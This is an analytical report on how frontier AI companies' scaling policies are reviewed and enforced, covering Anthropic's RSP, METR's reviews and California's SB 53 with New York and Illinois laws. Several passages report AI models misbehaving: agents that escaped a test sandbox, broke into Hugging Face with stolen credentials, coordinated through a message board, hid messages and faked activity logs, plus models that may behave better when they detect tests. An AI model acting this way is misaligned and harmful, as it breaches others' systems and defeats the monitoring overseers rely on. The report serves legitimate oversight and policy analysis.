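In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the RSP in its first year. Besides the late tests and the missing techniques, it had replaced the test tasks named in the policy for autonomous abilities without updating the policy, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

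It responded to three of them partly by changing the policy. It began to track the missing techniques systematically. The changes may have been reasonable, but the people who had broken the rules helped decide whether the rules were too strict.

Anthropic's internal review found small procedural errors, which the company published, but was less successful at catching the eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers. An officer who can veto a release or a hotline for worried employees is of little use against a fault that nobody has noticed.

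Former OpenAI employees have alleged a different kind of failure, in which the company had a procedure for preventing a release but people didn't follow it. In 2024 they wrote that GPT-4 had gone into use in India too early and in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. The alleged violation happened before the Preparedness Framework existed.

### Has anyone inside a company blocked a release?

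No internal officer, committee or trust at any of these companies is publicly known to have blocked a release that management wanted. Anthropic's delay of Mythos and OpenAI's suspension of some work on Astra were substantial, but nothing published suggests that a committee overruled the executives in either case.

The public might never learn of a successful veto, since management could withdraw its proposal as soon as the committee objected. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He is right that the public has seen no such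 evidence, but given this secrecy, it might see none even if the committee were doing its job well. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often the committee has demanded changes, without revealing anything about the models.

In the best-known confrontation between an internal body and management, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, and three safety-focused directors lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave if he didn't come back. The dispute wasn't about whether to release a particular model, so it doesn't directly test a scaling policy. Still, directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust could face the same resistance if they tried to replace Amodei.

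A committee that only wanted to delay one dangerous model would ask much less of the staff and might find more support. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees have signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

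## Can outsiders check that a policy is kept?

Anyone can read a scaling policy and form an opinion of its quality. An outsider needs internal records to check whether the company followed its own procedures. Judging whether the company is right about the danger from its models also requires confidential test results and enough expertise to notice what the tests missed. Companies have begun to show outsiders some of this material, largely on terms the companies set.

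### Grading the documents

Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve policies in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria, such as whether the company states how much risk it is willing to accept, and explained every score. A policy scores 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions, 25 percent for a partial answer with few details, and 75 percent for a thorough one with minor gaps. Phrases like "we may consider" score lower than "we will".

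The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. The four groups count equally, so Anthropic's scores of 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent average to 34 percent overall. OpenAI comes second with 33 percent and Cohere last with 8. The order at the top depends on the weights, since OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33 percent to 29 if governance didn't count.

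The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a benchmark they call aspirational. A company that copied the best answer from the twelve companies on each criterion would still score only 54 percent. But that is three times the median, so most companies could promise much more by copying what others already promise. Some of the best answers come from companies with less capable models. These companies may find it easier to promise a lot because they are under less pressure to carry it out.

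The Emirati company G42 scored 90 percent on outside audits, Anthropic 75 and OpenAI 50, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10 each. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

A good grade shows that a company has made specific promises, which it may not keep. The researchers point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. They didn't judge whether the promises were sensible. A company can score well for defining its thresholds clearly even if they are far too high to identify a dangerous model, while a careful company will score badly if it publishes little.

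Other graders have reached different results. SaferAI's researchers gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while the AI Lab Watch rating, which also counted evidence outside the policies, such as safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest, as it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of the RSP, which still contained the pause commitment.

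### Did the company follow its own procedure?

Anthropic promises in the RSP to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check things that no outsider could learn from published documents, such as whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted Risk Report and whether the board got its quarterly update on complaints.

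The review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes". It is well suited to finding lapses like Anthropic's late tests in 2024. It would probably not have found the eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, because finding it required examining the classifiers. Anthropic could pass the review even if its Risk Report were badly mistaken, as long as the right people had approved the report in the right order.

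Anthropic does not promise to publish the review's result or name the reviewer. Its independence rules for Risk Report reviewers don't apply to this review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no say in who carries it out. A confidential review can still help the directors, who may otherwise hear about compliance mainly from management, but it helps the public much less. If Anthropic published even a short list of the commitments the reviewer checked and any it found broken, outsiders could rely on more than the company's word.

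G42 also promises a yearly external audit of its compliance. OpenAI's framework provides for outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not of whether the company followed the framework.

### When must Anthropic get a second opinion?

The RSP requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic judges to be over the automated-research threshold, and it must be "significantly redacted", meaning that the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it.

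The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so management can't avoid a review by claiming the redactions are insignificant. The Trust can request a review even when neither condition is met, but that review may be private.

The definition of a highly capable model is more open to dispute. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, but it has also said that Mythos 5.2 had not met it. If the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, covers no model more advanced than Mythos 5.2, the company could argue that outside review is still optional.

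Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example because a model pretends to share its developer's goals. Reviewers also need a reason to be candid, so Anthropic should avoid teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with companies like itself. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults the board about its choice and needs the Trust's approval.

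Reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the evidence and the reasoning, explain any disagreements, recommend ways to reduce the risk and say whether the public redactions are reasonable. They can publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review, except for secrets such as a model's size or cost.

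These terms are good for a reviewer but have two weaknesses. Since July 2026, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. If it does, perhaps none of them will know enough to judge the overall risk. The RSP also does not require Anthropic to answer a critical review or reconsider its decision.

### METR's verdicts

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the RSP had any of these rules. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

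METR found the argument for this conclusion less convincing. It thought the model might have recognised some tests and behaved better in them, and it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer advising before a release would not have that evidence.

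Anthropic's February Risk Report also argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* covered a stronger set of models and raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic defended this estimate over more than 60 pages, arguing that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that its training and tests made severe hidden misalignment unlikely. It also thought that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

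On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. The reviewers put less trust in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

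Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company that argues its models are safe on the basis of their limited abilities needs a new argument whenever it trains a more capable model. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic had produced a system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1. If abilities keep growing, Anthropic will increasingly have to rely on its safeguards and alignment training, where METR found the evidence weakest.

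The review was also "relatively lightweight", in METR's words. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find gaps in the reasoning but couldn't check the company's logs to see whether the report described them accurately. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

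METR had much more evidence for its two November assessments of automated research, including extensive private data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR published its main conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers know how METR interpreted it but cannot judge whether they would have done the same.

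Some redactions hide less. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR reported that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

### How independent are the reviewers?

Reviewers depend on developers for access, even when developers don't pay them. METR (2026) carried out a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days of access to the model and ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

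Closer access can reveal what a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

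In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its scan had overlooked. METR didn't discover the incident itself, but Anthropic came across it because it had to collect transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

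Anthropic has since given outside reviewers more access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators have moved into the company's offices and can publish their conclusions without its approval. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. In September, it had pledged under a White House accord to use independent auditors or evaluators.

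Gyges (2026) rejected the idea a month before these terms came out, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standards of independence for accountants.

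The RSP's rules exclude some of these ties, such as romantic relationships and shared homes, but not friendships or shared offices. METR also helped develop the kind of policy it now checks, as did Karnofsky before he joined Anthropic. METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's arguments inadequate, so none of this seems to have made its reviews flattering. But a reviewer with no such ties might have been harsher or looked for different problems.

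Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors after a critical report, and the law backs their demands for changes. METR can publish a warning, but can't require Anthropic to act on it or even to let METR stay.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of evaluators but says that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. For example, METR's first alignment assessment will cover only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although METR can set its own priorities within it.

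Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could work covertly against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so a damaging account from an employee could stay private even if Apollo believes it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

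Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be useful, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying the firm gives the public less reason to rely on it as a check.

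### Is there an auditing profession to call on?

Financial auditors take fees from the companies they check, a conflict of interest that METR avoided in its unpaid work. To compensate, the law requires companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited, holds auditors to professional standards, and lets regulators punish auditors who break them. Anthropic needs an independent auditor for its accounts before it can sell shares to the public, but under the RSP it can usually choose whether anyone reviews its Risk Reports.

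Financial auditors also have an easier task in some ways than reviewers of AI models. They can compare a company's records with bank statements and invoices, and accounting rules specify how to treat most transactions. No agreed test can show that a model is free of hidden goals, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the risk even with the same evidence.

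The lack of established ways to review safety claims is the best support for the developers' reply to demands for stricter audits. Anthropic says in the RSP that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing Risk Reports, and calls its approach an experiment. If a law required a certificate of safety now, reviewers would have little basis for issuing one.

But companies can agree not to interfere with their critics before a profession exists. When SaferAI's researchers graded the policies of twelve companies, none had promised this. Anthropic has since promised reviewers under the RSP that it will not restrict what they publish, except for confidential information. It could also guarantee them access for a fixed period, so that they would not lose it for writing a critical report.

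## When does US state law make a policy enforceable?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If a developer breaks its own rules, the state's attorney general can ask a court to fine it. METR can report the breach but can't impose a fine. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which start to apply in 2027.

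State law requires developers to follow a framework, but most promises in scaling policies remain voluntary because Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet the law. The law also doesn't cover models trained with too little computing power.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Under the text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in its original run and another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore count, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500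 million in the previous calendar year.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The Act's thresholds are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which are thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

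The Act requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and the use of models inside the company, but it sets no minimum standard for any of them. Under OpenAI's legal framework, for example, the company "may" seek input from outside experts, so the attorney general would have little basis for suing it if it consulted none.

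The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need permission or have to give advance notice. The Act doesn't specify whether the old text still binds a developer that has changed its framework but not yet published the new version. Anthropic's RSP sets an earlier deadline, requiring the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

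When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Cal OES receives these through a confidential channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the public has no right to see them.

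Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. This ban also covers statements outside the legal framework, so it could apply to a claim in the RSP or a Risk Report. A company that breaks a promise it sincerely made probably hasn't made a false statement. But if Anthropic said it was running a safeguard that it had knowingly switched off, the attorney general could act even if the safeguard appeared only in the RSP.

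The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic, for example, had an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If it made inaccurate claims about the classifiers during that time, it could argue that it acted in good faith because it didn't know about the gap, but it would also have to show that it had checked the classifiers well enough to be reasonably confident in them.

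A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and the leading developers have many times that revenue. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the total could be higher if a court counted each model or each day separately. The Act doesn't let the state block a release.

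### What New York and Illinois add

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", so she negotiated changes with legislators before signing it in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 brings the law closer to California's. Illinois followed in July with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

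| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million ($1 million for a first violation) | $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

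All three states require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules under the RAISE Act, so it may be able to clarify or tighten developers' duties without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services has much narrower powers under SB 53. It can let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is at least as strict, but it can't decide what a good framework should contain.

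Illinois has made the more important addition, which is to require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. In California, the attorney general mostly depends on whistleblowers, journalists or the company itself to learn of a breach, whereas an auditor can look for breaches that nobody has reported. But the first audits are at least a year away. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027.

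### One promise in two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and describe what it considered best practice, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53, leaving the Preparedness Framework to cover practices that go further than the law requires.

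Companies have good reasons for having two documents. The states and the European Union have their own definitions, which don't match those in the companies' policies. A company may also be more willing to try an ambitious safeguard if it can't be fined for failing. But the company decides which promises go into which document, and therefore which ones a state can enforce.

OpenAI calls its most severe rating for hacking Critical in the Preparedness Framework and Tier 3 in the Governance Framework, but the definitions are nearly identical.

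The documents differ about what OpenAI must do next. The Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Governance Framework, which is the legal document, contains no promise to halt development, but in it OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

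If OpenAI continued to train such a model without specifying the safeguards, but didn't release it, it would break its promise in the Preparedness Framework, but California probably couldn't penalise it. If OpenAI then released the model despite finding the risk unacceptable, it would also break the Governance Framework, and the attorney general could sue. The first case is close to what happened in August 2026, when OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra although it couldn't rule out a Critical rating.

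The attorney general could reply that the Governance Framework says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions. It also says that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests that OpenAI shouldn't continue if it isn't. A court might accept this, but a penalty is easier to defend when it rests on a clear promise, and OpenAI itself decides what level of risk is acceptable.

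A developer's legal compliance framework sometimes covers risks that its voluntary policy doesn't. OpenAI's compliance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, although most of its tiers for them are exploratory. Its Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion and has no threshold for loss of control. Anthropic says that its compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, for which the RSP has no threshold. California might therefore have more to enforce for a model like Mythos than a reader of the RSP would expect.

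Anthropic also argued in December 2025 that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning transparency commitments when competition intensified. Two months later, it removed the pause commitment from its RSP. It announced the new version publicly, but the Act's rule on justifying changes did not apply because the RSP was not Anthropic's legal framework under the Act.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

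The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the Act taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Altman said it was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity.

For that rating, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Nolan (2026) reports both sides' arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

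OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card. Its tests had found no long-range autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for this ability and was relying on proxies.

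The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The Midas Project's reading is better, because the framework attaches the requirement to the High rating for cybersecurity and treats long-range autonomy separately, as a research category. If OpenAI can add a condition in a system card on the day of a release, outsiders can learn little from the published framework about what OpenAI has promised. A narrower rule might still be sensible, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to misbehave, but OpenAI could have amended the framework to include it.

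To win a penalty, the attorney general would have to show, beyond a bad interpretation, that the model had used more than 10^26 operations, that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, and that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI's reported defence doesn't challenge the first two points. Good faith might not help the company, since the Act's exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework, though it could persuade a court to set a smaller penalty.

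The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In September, the San Francisco news site Mission Local published a long account of the law's record, which mentions no action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

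OpenAI published its Governance Framework less than four months after the complaint. Its cybersecurity tier closely matches High, but it omits the disputed requirement and promises only "appropriate" safeguards. If OpenAI released a similar model today, the Midas Project could still accuse it of breaking the Preparedness Framework, but would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken the law.

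### Why the break-ins of 2026 went unreported

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside world. They used this flaw to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

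The models then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers, using stolen credentials and other methods. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later.

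A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found that the agents had coordinated. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents discovered a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. Agents left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They had also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

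SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: injury or death from unauthorised access to a model's weights, injury or death from a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

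The fourth kind of reportable incident doesn't require harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined these conditions soon after OpenAI's disclosure and concluded that the attack was arguably not reportable.

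The first condition now looks easier to meet than it did when Arnold and Llerena wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The secret messages and faked logs suggest that they had. The second condition is probably met too. KQED reads the Act as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not to make the models deceive OpenAI.

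The third condition is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena think the limited damage makes it hard to connect the attack with a future catastrophe. But the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a highly damaging cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and models that attack an outside company on their own initiative are surely some evidence of that risk. Snow gave the state's view before METR and Redwood published their findings, and a court might disagree with him. However, the developer must first decide whether an incident is reportable, and with three disputed conditions it will usually have an argument for not reporting it.

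Even if a report had been mandatory, the state might have learned very little from it, because a developer must give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily published more. The law also did not cover other break-ins, including those that Anthropic and Meta disclosed and an attack on a German website in May, which Reuters connected to OpenAI's agents.

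Besides its reporting rule, SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that models used internally will get around oversight. OpenAI's Governance Framework, published before the attack, says the company runs models in a sandbox with restricted access to the outside world. OpenAI did have such a sandbox, but it failed. The attorney general would have to argue that OpenAI had promised a secure sandbox, which the document doesn't clearly say.

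State officials have other ways to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an inquiry into the attack, and 15 states have demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But these officials acted after the attack became public, and a reporting law should help them learn of an incident that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

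The New York and Illinois laws won't solve this problem, because they define a critical safety incident in the same way. Illinois will require faster reports, normally within 72 hours, according to Greenberg Traurig, but that won't help when an incident falls outside the definition.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and exposing its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

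In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, points out that large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI says its own new controls have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's motives may well be mixed. Still, the Act's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so legislators could adopt the proposal without burdening small startups.

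Arnold and Llerena recommend going further by requiring reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. They would also let a public agency update the list and investigate. They suggest regular reports on unreleased models too, with minimum requirements for the underlying risk assessments. SB 53 already requires summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but it sets no minimum, so a company that assesses less has less to report.

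### Most of Anthropic's models may be too small

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are therefore not frontier models under the Act.

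SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report or report a critical safety incident for those models. The required framework and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk cover only frontier models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the law does not require it to continue. The Act's whistleblower protections are broader because they refer to general-purpose models of any size.

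The law probably still applies to Anthropic, at least in part. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the law applies to Anthropic's most capable models but not to many of the others. Outsiders can't easily tell which models it applies to, since Kaplan says that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

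The threshold will also cover less as training becomes more efficient. In the RSP's example, developers use computing power three times as efficiently each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when California enacted the law in September 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The most capable models would stay above the threshold if developers also tripled the computing power they used, as in the same example, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it often didn't need to.

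Governor Gavin Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He said the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same weakness. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

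California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover a model and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Companies can predict whether a model will cross a threshold based on computing power, but this is hard for outsiders to verify. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would fit the law's purpose better, but a developer might not know until after training whether its model had crossed it.

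The simplest improvement would be to lower the compute threshold. This would bring some smaller companies under the law, but the revenue test would still exempt them from the framework requirement and most other duties. The change would mainly affect high-revenue companies that have learned to train dangerous models with less compute.

### Should the state enforce rules that companies write?

The best argument for SB 53 is that legislators don't yet know which safeguards to require. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the state too late to prevent serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. The state can then use what it learns to write stricter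 laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, agrees that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules.

In 2025, xAI faced no legal penalty when it released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. A large developer that did the same today with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations would violate SB 53. The law also bars such a developer from abandoning its framework altogether, which it could do when these policies were purely voluntary.

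Critics usually say the law demands too little. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes it. He thought this made a violation by OpenAI "especially embarrassing".

More seriously, the law can discourage companies from making strong promises. A company that promises to halt development can be fined if it doesn't, while one that promises "appropriate" safeguards faces little risk. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting a few minimum requirements, such as putting safeguards in place and testing them before releasing a model above the company's own threshold. Companies would still decide how to meet these requirements.

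Verification is also weak so far. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to receive and review reports, but doesn't let it inspect a company or demand its test results. At present the state relies on trusting companies for most of what happens before a release. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California must develop better ways to evaluate models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

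Illinois's audits could help, especially if the auditors can see internal records. Auditors could establish, for instance, whether the safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute were in place. But an auditor who checks compliance with a vague framework will rarely find a breach.

### Could Congress override the states?

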